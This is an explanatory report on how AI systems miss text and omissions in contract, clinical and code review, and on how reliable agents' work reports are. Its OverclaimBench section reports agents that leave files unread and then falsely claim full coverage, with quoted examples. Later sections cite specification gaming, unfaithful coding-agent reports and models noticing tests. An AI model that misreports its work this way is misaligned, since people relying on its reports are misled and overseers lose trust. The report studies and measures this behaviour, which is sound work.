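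Scanning reads the document in overlapping windows, here 312 tokens long and starting every 156 tokens. The model answers the question for each window, and the software keeps the most confident answer. This raised the released model's score from 28 to 40 percent and beat a single 2,048-token window by 7.8 points, but a 1,800-token document needed 11 passes instead of one. Using half the window for the start of the document and half for the end gained 5.5 points and required no more computation, but it still left out text in the middle.

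Khan and T think scanning helped because the model is less distracted in a short window. They note that there is little reason to choose by confidence when confidence doesn't indicate whether the evidence was present. In contracts, a rule and its exception may also fall in different windows, so the model answers from half of the provision each time.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of windows grows. For a yes/no question, the scan keeps the highest probability of "yes" from any window, which suits claims that a clause is present. But a 190,000-token agreement would need about 1,200 windows. If each window had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false "yes", and the errors were independent, about 70 percent of agreements that long without the clause would get at least one false "yes".

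These results come from one small model reading artificial documents. A language model wrote and labelled the short texts, the filler came from a few dozen sentences, and each question had at most 36 items. In any system, text outside the input cannot affect the answer, but how badly filler distracts a model will vary. Current large models could fit an 1,800-token document into their input many times over. Laya can only choose among the options it receives, so it cannot report that a document breaks off in mid-sentence, as a model that writes its answers could.

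### How truncation can distort a benchmark

Truncation can also mislead the people who evaluate these systems. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compared ways of building Certo, a model that picks the action a written rule requires. One design reads the situation, the rules and a candidate action together. Another saves computation by encoding the candidates separately so that it can reuse them. On the harder questions, taken from real insurance, policy and contract documents, the first analysis found no advantage in reading everything together.

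The joint design did poorly on long documents because it placed the candidate action last and the software cut long inputs from the end. The model therefore received some or all of the rules but not the action it was supposed to judge. Some inputs ran to 3,649 tokens, but the windows held 640 or 704, so only 29 of the 67 hard questions fitted. The joint design got 19 of those 29 right and the other design got 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The joint design got only three of the remaining 38 right. Its pooled score of 33 percent combines these two results, so it doesn't measure either how well the design applied rules or how it performed on cut text.

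The study also reports results on contract questions by length. Certo answered 87.0 percent correctly on 332 items that fitted the window and 56.9 percent on 144 that did not. The 30-point gap may overstate the effect of truncation on real contracts, because the cut contracts are also longer and may be harder to understand even in full. The researchers did not rescore the same contracts with a wider window to check. Khan and T's experiment uses less realistic documents but makes a sounder comparison, because it keeps each text the same while changing its position and the window.

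### When models decline to answer

Many review tools use models that can return "insufficient evidence" as an answer. How useful that is depends on whether they return it in the right cases.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Sufficient Context*. They called a context sufficient for a question if it had enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information did not count. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, to sort questions by this definition, and it agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 examples. The larger models of the time did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not.

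Supplying passages also made the models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6 percent with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure fell from 84.1 to 52 percent. Some of this drop is appropriate, since many of the passages contained the answer. But some of the new answers were wrong, and the researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

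Models also gave the right answer for 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to facts the model had learned in training, along with lucky guesses on yes/no questions and inferences that filled a small gap. Remembered facts are much less useful for reviewing a private contract, but lucky guesses can still make a compliance tool look more accurate than it is if its output is usually "complies" or "does not comply".

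Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would have discarded those correct answers, so the researchers combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers were wrong. Withholding the riskiest answers raised accuracy on the rest by 2 to 10 percent. To reduce computation, they split long contexts into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labelled the whole context sufficient if any piece was. That works for claims that something is present in the text, but not for claims that something is absent, such as "no clause breaks the policy".

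Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about whether models abstain. The table sets out their tests beside the earlier one.

| Study | What the model received | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Passages too incomplete to settle the question | Reason step by step | Often a wrong answer |
| Setiawan | Five search results without the answer | Abstain if the context is insufficient | Answered 1 percent or less |
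| Setiawan | One altered passage giving a wrong answer, and four without an answer | Abstain if the context is insufficient | Answered 41.6 percent |
| Fasolino | Three true passages on other topics | Use only the passages, or reply that there is not enough information | Answered none of 147 |

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different evidence. The misleading version replaced the answer in a genuine passage with a plausible wrong one. In one example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer, with the birthplace and other details unchanged. The models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they often answered when it was wrong, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient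 before answering reduced the answer rate only from 41.6 to 37.8 percent.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that Setiawan also used. When given off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer 83.7 percent of the questions from memory. The runs covered only 37 distinct questions, so they are weaker evidence than 147 separate questions would be. Fasolino also tested the model with altered versions of the relevant passages. Of the questions it had answered correctly with unaltered passages, it failed to answer 36 percent correctly when one passage was altered and 72 percent when all three were. Some of these failures were abstentions rather than false answers.

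The two studies therefore agree that small models given a clear instruction abstain when the passages contain nothing that looks like an answer, but often answer anyway when a passage seems to contain one. In a contract, that passage is most likely to be a clause whose later amendment the software has cut. Neither study tested superseded clauses, but telling the model to abstain if the context is insufficient would be unlikely to help, because the context would look sufficient.

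Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory and abstaining if the two conflicted. This reduced answers based on misleading passages to 13.3 percent, but the models then answered only a third of the questions for which they had good evidence, down from 79 percent. The check would be of little use for a private contract, because the model would have no memory of its contents.

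Abstention also depends on the kind of question. Setiawan and Fasolino mostly asked for facts such as a name, a place or a number. If no suitable fact is on the page, there is nothing to copy, so abstaining is easy. But if the question is whether a document mentions insurance, a page that doesn't mention it looks like evidence for "no". That may be why the small models in Min and colleagues' tests so often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown". A good abstention score on factual questions is therefore weak evidence about how well a tool reports missing clauses.

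There is less evidence about the newest large models. Setiawan tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and he says that the largest models remain untested in his set-up. He cites RefusalBench, a 2026 benchmark on which models correctly decided whether to refuse in fewer than half of the multi-document queries. Studies that ask models to find what is missing from a text include more recent systems.

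### Finding deleted lines

These tests measure whether the model can compare a complete source with an incomplete document and identify what is missing, much as a reviewer compares a contract with a policy or template. The model receives all the text it needs, so its mistakes are errors on text it has read.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave the model both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A model that listed every missing line along with an equal number of wrong ones would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 67 percent.

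The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, scored 71.2 percent on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 percent. These models were current in June 2025 but are now several generations old. No model exceeded 40 percent on the code changes. The documents averaged only 2,700 tokens, so length was not the main obstacle. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the insertions in poems and scored at least 86 percent on code.

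Scores were also lower when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for contract review, where the omission that matters may be a single sentence.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to others. They reason that a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by 35.7 percent on average.

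Someone looking for an unknown omission can't use this remedy, because placing the marker requires knowing where the gap is. But software that truncates a document can record where it cut the text, so it could add a note that 130 pages are missing. A retrieval system could likewise mark the gaps between the passages it returns. AbsenceBench did not test whether such notices make models less likely to assert that something is absent, but adding them takes almost no effort.

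Up-to-date scores are hard to find. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists the original 14 models. A third-party leaderboard, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, has May 2026 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the top models in the original table. It wrote code to make the comparison and scored 98.6 percent on poems, 100 percent on numbers and 44.7 percent on code changes. These scores come from a validation set, so they may not be strictly comparable with the 2025 figures.

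The near-perfect scores still suggest that ordinary comparison software is a practical option when a complete reference text exists, as it does for a contract on the buyer's own template. The software can list every deleted line, but the reviewer needs a model or a person to judge whether a supplier's different wording has the same effect.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models to review lists of acceptable answers without a complete original to compare against. Some lists contained a wrong item and some were missing a right one. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters were six to seven times better at catching wrong items than missing ones. They readily suggested additions, about one per list even when nothing was missing, but when two items were missing, they recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time.

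The same study also tested GPT-5.1, a frontier model from OpenAI, and found a smaller gap of 1.4 to 1.5 times. But the researchers conclude that the stronger model was mainly more willing to add items and no better at finding the missing ones. In a compliance tool, this would mean more reports of missing clauses, including more false ones. Raw detection rates reported without false alarms can therefore overstate progress.

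### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed study of omissions, by Fox and colleagues, examines notes of medical consultations. AI systems write such notes, doctors sign them, and companies use language models to check them. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and he and his colleagues recommend a method they designed themselves. They have published the benchmark, the prompts and the models' judgements, so others can repeat the tests.

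Clinicians' notes were a poor standard for judging accuracy because every note the researchers checked differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note in each of two public collections. The researchers therefore listed the facts in the transcripts and corrected the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with one sound note and one flawed copy. The copy lacked a fact, such as an allergy, in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered statement in the other 202. Removing a fact completely was harder than expected, and about 44 percent of attempts failed a later check, often because the note still gave the fact elsewhere.

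The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the checking model scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half. The eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, which is the gap described earlier. The lowest omission scores are partly explained by the instructions, because four versions were instructed only to check that the transcript supported the note's statements. The four that were also instructed to check completeness still scored poorly on omissions, at 0.54 to 0.63.

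Paired discrimination also overstates how well a checker would work in practice, where it must decide whether to flag a single note without a perfect copy for comparison. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of sound ones. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged more than 40 percent of notes with omissions, but also about 32 percent of sound ones.

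Changing the instructions mostly raised or lowered detection and false alarms together. A prompt in use at Composo said that omissions were not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1 to 25.6 percent. False alarms stayed at 12.1 percent, which the researchers considered too high for practical use. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped little, and an automated search for better prompts produced no gain on notes that were not used in the search.

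Checkers built on a second family of models were also worse at catching omissions than other errors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the checkers scored about 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, but about 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The better one flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and less than 4 percent of sound notes, an improvement on the first model. Physicians in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the imbalance may be specific to machines.

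### Checking facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the fact-by-fact check, and both did better. In their main method, one model call lists the facts in the transcript, usually about 39, without seeing the note. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The system then checks whether the note contains each fact, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the sound ones.

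The alternative is a single prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check each one before giving a score. With this prompt, the model caught 36.9 percent of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2 percent. The prompt only worked when the model could reason at length. In a smaller test with a short answer limit, the model caught about 10 percent of omissions, with nearly as many false alarms.

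The effect of these rates is easier to see in an invented batch of 1,000 notes, 200 of which lack an important fact.

| Method | Correct flags | False alarms | Notes with omissions left unflagged | Share of unflagged notes with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scoring checker of the original eight | 17 | 52 | 183 | 19.7% |
| Separate check for each fact | 49 | 21 | 151 | 16.2% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 74 | 50 | 126 | 14.4% |

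Most flags from either of the newer methods are correct, so they are worth acting on. The lack of a flag is much less informative. One in five of all the notes had an omission, and so did about one in seven of those the single prompt left unflagged. At these rates, the methods can identify notes for a human to review, but they can't certify that a note is complete.

The separate checks cost about 45 cents a note and identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin. The single prompt costs about 5 cents but returns only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note to find the problem.

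Most of the improvement came from requiring a verdict on each fact. On a held-out part of the benchmark, giving an ordinary checker the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for separate verdicts raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts lost much of this benefit, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6 percent of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6 percent. Similarly, a contract tool could report "97 percent compliant" when the missing 3 percent is the insurance clause.

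The method should transfer fairly easily to contracts, because a policy is already a list of required terms. But it only helps with text the system has received. If the input stops at page 170, a separate check for a clause on page 260 will report that the clause is absent, and the precise wording may make the false report more convincing. A list of required terms also does not cover unwanted ones. A score based on the share of facts present did poorly on added and altered statements, so Fox and colleagues recommend running a second checker for those.

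Both methods almost always missed notes in which a fact survived only in the wrong place. In 57 of the test pairs, the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere, usually under another heading. The separate checks flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. It is debatable whether such a note is deficient, since someone who reads it all will still find the information. In a contract, however, losing the main statement can be decisive. If Schedule 2 is missing, a clause that mentions "the insurance required by Schedule 2" shows that the parties had insurance in mind, but not what cover the supplier must carry.

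Human judgement gives the study only limited support. Fox, a physician and co-author, looked at ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary checker disagreed. He didn't know which method had produced which result, and he agreed with the separate checks every time. An independent clinician tested the scale for grading importance, but nobody outside the author group has judged the checkers' output on the benchmark.

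The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, and the rates changed a great deal. The separate checks flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4 percent of notes that an earlier review had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Real notes leave out many facts, and some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold using the real notes, it caught 32.2 percent of the omissions with 5.2 percent false alarms. They did not reset the separate checks, so they have not shown that any setting keeps that method's false alarms below 10 percent on real notes.

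## Agents that choose what to read and then report on it

In the experiments with cut and deleted text, researchers decided what the model received. An agent chooses what to read, so it can leave text unread even when everything would fit in its context window. A job typically starts with an instruction and a folder, and a file's contents enter the window only when the agent opens or searches the file. Each step takes time and uses tokens, and the agent can usually write its report before it has opened every file.

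Selective reading is often sensible. The danger is that the agent reports, or lets the reader assume, that it read everything. A finding of "no problem" then appears to cover files the agent never opened.

### How OverclaimBench works

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. In their test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent is told to review a folder and write a one-page brief that explains how it scoped the review. Of the twelve models they tested, eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own command-line software. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

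| Task | Files scored | Tokens in folder | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The smallest context window among the proprietary models was 500,000 tokens, so even the largest folder would have filled only 76 percent of it. The researchers can't rule out that context limits affected the open-weight models.

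Before running any agent, the researchers planted the defects and listed every line needed to identify each one. In the infrastructure folder, for example, they switched off the response to a fraud alarm. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and had to stop reporting it once the researchers repaired the files.

Software then measured coverage from the record of the agent's tool calls. A file counted as touched if a tool had shown the agent at least one line that appeared in no other file. A defect counted as read only if the agent had received every line on the list. If a run left any file untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the coverage data and judged whether the agent had disclosed the gap, failed to disclose it or falsely claimed a full reading.

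### Incomplete reviews and missed defects

Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file untouched. Of the reports from those runs, 409 falsely claimed a complete reading and another 213 did not disclose the gap, so 80.4 percent were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

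Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they had not. The first figure is the recall on text read, *r* in the remaining-risk formula, for these defects. Together with the overall miss rate, the two figures imply that the agents had not read all the evidence for about four in five of the defects they missed. These agents would therefore gain more from opening the remaining files than from reading more accurately. Misreading was the larger problem for Laya, the small classifier in the truncation experiments.

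The agents did make some errors on text they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The researchers suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and didn't check the one on the page. A contract reviewer could similarly describe the usual version of a clause when the supplier has changed a word in it.

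The miss rate also differed by type of report.

| Type of review | Runs | Chances to report a defect | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 1,055 | 342 | 32.4% |
| Left a gap undisclosed | 213 | 650 | 273 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full reading | 409 | 1,237 | 720 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 478 | 367 | 76.8% |

Even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects, partly because an agent can touch a file without reading much of it. In nearly 18 percent of these runs, the agent read less than half of the lines.

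The agents that admitted they had not read everything had the highest miss rate, but the admission probably did not cause the misses. Agents made such admissions more often in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to detect. Reports with such an admission are also less misleading, because the reader can see that a clean result covers only part of the folder.

Suppose a folder has a 20 percent chance of containing one serious problem, equally likely to be in any file, and an agent finds 83.2 percent of the problems in the files it reads. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 files but reported reading all 240 in full. After a clean result, a reader who believed that report would use the remaining-risk formula to calculate a 4.0 percent risk, when the actual risk was 19.9 percent. In another run, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the proofs line by line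 and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. Had that review found nothing, the reader could have calculated a remaining risk of about 16 percent and known which files to open next.

### One release check, three reports

In one published transcript from the release check, Claude Opus 5 had to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The agent opened 175 of the 221 files and received about 66 percent of the lines. It found three of the four defects, including a function that checked permission for only the first account in a batch before posting every entry. The fourth defect, which made the running balance on account statements ignore the direction of each entry, was in one of the 46 files the agent never opened.

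The agent nevertheless wrote in its final message "I read all 221 modules" and added that this was "not a sample". A manager reading the message would have seen three serious and correct findings, which make the claim more believable, and would have had no reason to look at the other 46 files.

GPT-5.6-terra left 85 files unopened in the same task. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the agent. In a different run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the other 120 or so for particular faults. It missed two defects, both in files it had read in full, so the candid reviewer found fewer defects than the one that overclaimed. Smyth and colleagues selected transcripts for clear wording and then for low coverage, so these examples are unusually plain.

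### Handing the work to subagents

Many agents can divide a job among subagents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the work and report back. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
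|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents clearly improved the reviews. Fewer were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46 to 30.5 percent of all runs. But agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. In the Claude family, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 65 to 88 percent. In the GPT family, that share was above 90 percent for every model, with or without subagents.

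The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may differ in other ways, since delegation removed many of the gaps that were easy to close. The main agent may also not know what its subagents skipped, because it mostly sees their summaries. The experiment did not test this, but it would fit a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges in Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a report on its testing before release, includes a review by another Claude model. The review cites internal evidence that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

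### Two hypotheses about training

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce overclaiming. They tested neither, so both remain hypotheses.

The first explanation is specification gaming, in which the model learns to satisfy the measure used to reward it without achieving what its developers wanted. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims complete work to one that admits a gap, so training would penalise the model for admitting gaps. In support, the researchers cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, an earlier model, made false claims because its graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

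Under the second hypothesis, goal misgeneralisation, a model could learn to report work it hasn't done even if no grader ever rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always finished them, a habit of doing the work and a habit of claiming to have done it would have earned the same reward. The model could have learned either one, and the difference would show only when a job became long or tedious.

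The right fix depends on which hypothesis is correct. If graders reward false reports, they need to see the record of what the agent did. If training tasks were too easy, developers need to add longer ones that agents often leave unfinished. OpenAI has tried something similar by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

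Some cases may have a simpler explanation. Models have difficulty noticing deleted text, and an unopened file similarly leaves little in the context to notice. But this does not explain why an agent would add that its review was "not a sample".

### How far the results apply

The rates should not be read as typical of all agent work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, with large folders and evidence spread across several files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results for that model or its developer. Running each task twenty times shows how much an agent varies on that task, but five tasks is a small sample.

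Three of the five tasks used code, one used mathematical proofs, and one used a software team's backlog; none used contracts. The same behaviour seems likely with a loan file or a folder of supplier agreements, which also contains many documents with a decisive detail in one of them. A single 300-page agreement is less similar to the tasks. Agents read the smallest share of the text in the two tasks without code, so there is no sign that prose encourages fuller reading, although those tasks also had the largest collections of files.

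The results are open to some doubt because a model decided whether each report was misleading and whether it identified each defect. When the researchers had the same model judge the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91 percent of them. The model was mostly consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistakes. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading.

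Counting undisclosed gaps as misleading is also debatable, since an agent can prepare a useful planning brief without opening every ticket. This matters most for Grok-4.6, which did not disclose the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and made an explicit false claim in only eight. Even if undisclosed gaps are not counted as misleading, 52.8 percent of incomplete reviews across all models made a claim that the tool record contradicts.

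A file counts as touched if the agent saw even one line of it in a search result, which favours the agents. Agents read every measurable line in only 19.3 percent of runs, so well over 67.9 percent of runs were incomplete in the ordinary sense.

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The researchers used neutral prompts to reduce this risk, and argue that if agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching, the true rates are higher than the measured ones. This may be a bigger problem in future tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

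### Evidence from developers and from real work

Anthropic reports much lower figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a classifier that searches training episodes for final reports that contradict what the model did. In training environments shared with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18 percent of episodes for the new model and 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6. In separate simulated scenarios, the new model made fewer false claims of completion than its predecessors.

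Results for one earlier model, Claude Fable 5, varied widely by test. The classifier flagged 0.20 percent of its training episodes. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that cites Anthropic's June system card, the model wrote dishonest summaries 4.6 percent of the time when asked to describe a coding session with failed tests and unfinished features. For Sonnet 4.6, an older model, the figure was 65.2 percent. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 39 percent of runs.

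These figures can all be right. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and its total includes every kind of training task, presumably many that the model completed. In the summary test, the failed tests are part of the session the model must describe, while OverclaimBench requires the agent to keep track of what it did not open. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that newer models misreport visible failures less often, but weak evidence of how they report on files they did not open.

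The system card for Opus 5 also reports mixed results. Anthropic measured a substantial improvement in how often the model disclosed bad or lazy behaviour, which fits its ranking as the least misleading model in OverclaimBench. But outside users who tried it before release noticed that it sometimes did less than they asked, for example by investigating too little. In training, it sometimes claimed to have run checks that did not appear in its reasoning.

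The problem appears to be common in ordinary use as well as in tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the session record and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work in 162 of them (37 percent). They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. The largest group, about a third, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, but it had not changed separate controls on the same page.

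Agents' reports seem much more reliable when they admit falling short than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer can usually accept an agent's admission of a gap and should spend the time checking claims that nothing is missing.

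### Measuring coverage from the log

A firm that relies on an agent's review should therefore use the tool log to determine what the agent read. People also sign for documents they haven't read, but an agent's software can record every passage the agent received. The firm needs a list of all the files supplied and, for each one, the pages or characters that reached the agent or a subagent. Ordinary software can compare the two and attach a list of unread files to the report, without relying on the agent's own account.

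The log has to record the text returned, not just the file name or command. A log that listed only the files each command used would make GPT-5.6-terra's compilation of 221 modules look like full coverage. The matching method in OverclaimBench would also need to change for contracts, because it ignores lines that appear in more than one file, and two agreements on the same template may differ only in their names, dates and prices. A search result showing the supplier's name could then count a whole agreement as touched. Recording page ranges avoids this.

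Checking other claims in the report requires more than a list of pages. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract each claim from a report and compare it with the session record. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60 percent when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. A second model can be a useful check if it has the session record, though it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

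With a complete log, the firm can see which supplied files the agent skipped and have them read before it sends a termination notice or releases a payment. It can't use the log to rule out misreading or to find documents that nobody supplied.

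## Error rates when the document is supplied in full

If the log shows that every page of every file reached the model, coverage is complete, and the remaining risk after a clean result depends on how common the problem is and on recall, the *r* in the remaining-risk formula. In tests on complete contracts, recall ranged from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. Part of that range comes from differences between models, and the rest from what the researchers asked for, what they counted as finding it, and how readily each system reported something.

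### One model, scores from 32 to 95 percent

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen models on the same public legal benchmarks, with identical prompts and grading. Most of them work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, and their report introduces the company's own model. The table gives some of their results for three models from other companies. All three models now have successors.

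| Benchmark | Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | Multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam | 94.7% | 93.6% | 95.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal assignments done as an agent | 86.9% | 76.1% | 55.5% |
| LegalBench | 162 legal reasoning tasks | 81.8% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| ContractScrub | Finding drafting errors in contracts | 61.7% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
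| Query Sufficiency | Noticing that a legal question omits necessary facts | 57.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| PRBench Hard | Difficult professional questions, graded against a checklist | 31.5% | 31.3% | 29.3% |

A seller of contract software built on Opus 4.8 could truthfully quote any figure in the Opus column. The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Gemini scores highest on the bar exam but trails Opus by 31 points on agent work, so a bar exam score is poor evidence of how many mistakes a model will find in a contract.

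### Drafting errors

Lawyers call the final check of a contract "scrubbing". They look for misused defined terms, references to the wrong clause and inconsistent language. The task seems well suited to software, since it needs patience more than judgement and all the evidence is in the document.

*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) is the first benchmark for this task. Nine lawyers, each with at least eight years in practice, re-annotated contracts from CUAD, a public collection with expert labels, and inserted errors. The benchmark has 3,014 test items in 44 contracts and covers nine kinds of error. Its main measure is macro-average recall, which is the share of errors found of each kind, averaged so that rare kinds count as much as common ones. The designers prioritized recall because a missed error is costly.

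The version of *ContractScrub* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reported only one model above 0.60. In the abstract of the August version, Bang and colleagues report that one model reached 0.75. Neither abstract names the model, so the increase could come from a better model or a revised test. In tests by Chen and colleagues, some of whom also built ContractScrub, two models scored above 0.60 and none came near 0.75. Thomson Reuters' large model scored 0.56, behind all three models in the table. This is some reassurance that the company did not design the test to favor its product.

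Even at a recall of 0.75, a review would typically miss five of a contract's 20 drafting errors. Recall also ignores false reports, so a tool that flagged every sentence would score a perfect 1. *Better Call CLAUSE* reports a result close to this extreme. When asked whether a CUAD contract contained a planted discrepancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for more than 90 percent of contracts with one. Its overall accuracy was below 50 percent, and the published figures imply that it also answered yes for about 95 percent of contracts without one, so its answer was almost no help in telling the two apart.

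### Finding clauses

CUAD covers 510 contracts and 41 kinds of clause. Its test set has one question for each kind of clause in each of 102 contracts, or 4,182 questions in total. For 2,938 of them, the contract has no such clause. Tekin used this set to evaluate a public version of RoBERTa, a small language model much older than today's chat assistants. The model read each contract in overlapping windows, so no text was cut. Tekin used other contracts to set the thresholds, aiming for 90 percent recall on them.

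| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2,172 of 2,643 labelled passages found | 82.2% |
| Precision by CUAD's formula | 2,172 passages found, against 24,272 wrong extracts | 8.2% |
| Share of extracts that match a labelled passage | 6,192 of 30,464 | 20.3% |
| Questions with no answer that got one anyway | 1,335 of 2,938 | 45.4% |

The two precision figures differ because CUAD's formula counts a passage once, even when several overlapping extracts match it. A reviewer who opened all of the roughly 300 extracts per contract would find about one in five relevant, though many would repeat each other, and would still miss nearly five labelled passages per contract. Nobody measured whether reviewing the extracts is quicker than reading the contract.

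The high recall target caused much of this excess. For some kinds of clause the system could not reach 90 percent recall, so Tekin's rule used the lowest available threshold. The system then returned a non-disparagement clause for all 95 contracts that had none. These results come from one old model under one policy, and the model may have seen some of the contracts used to set the thresholds during training.

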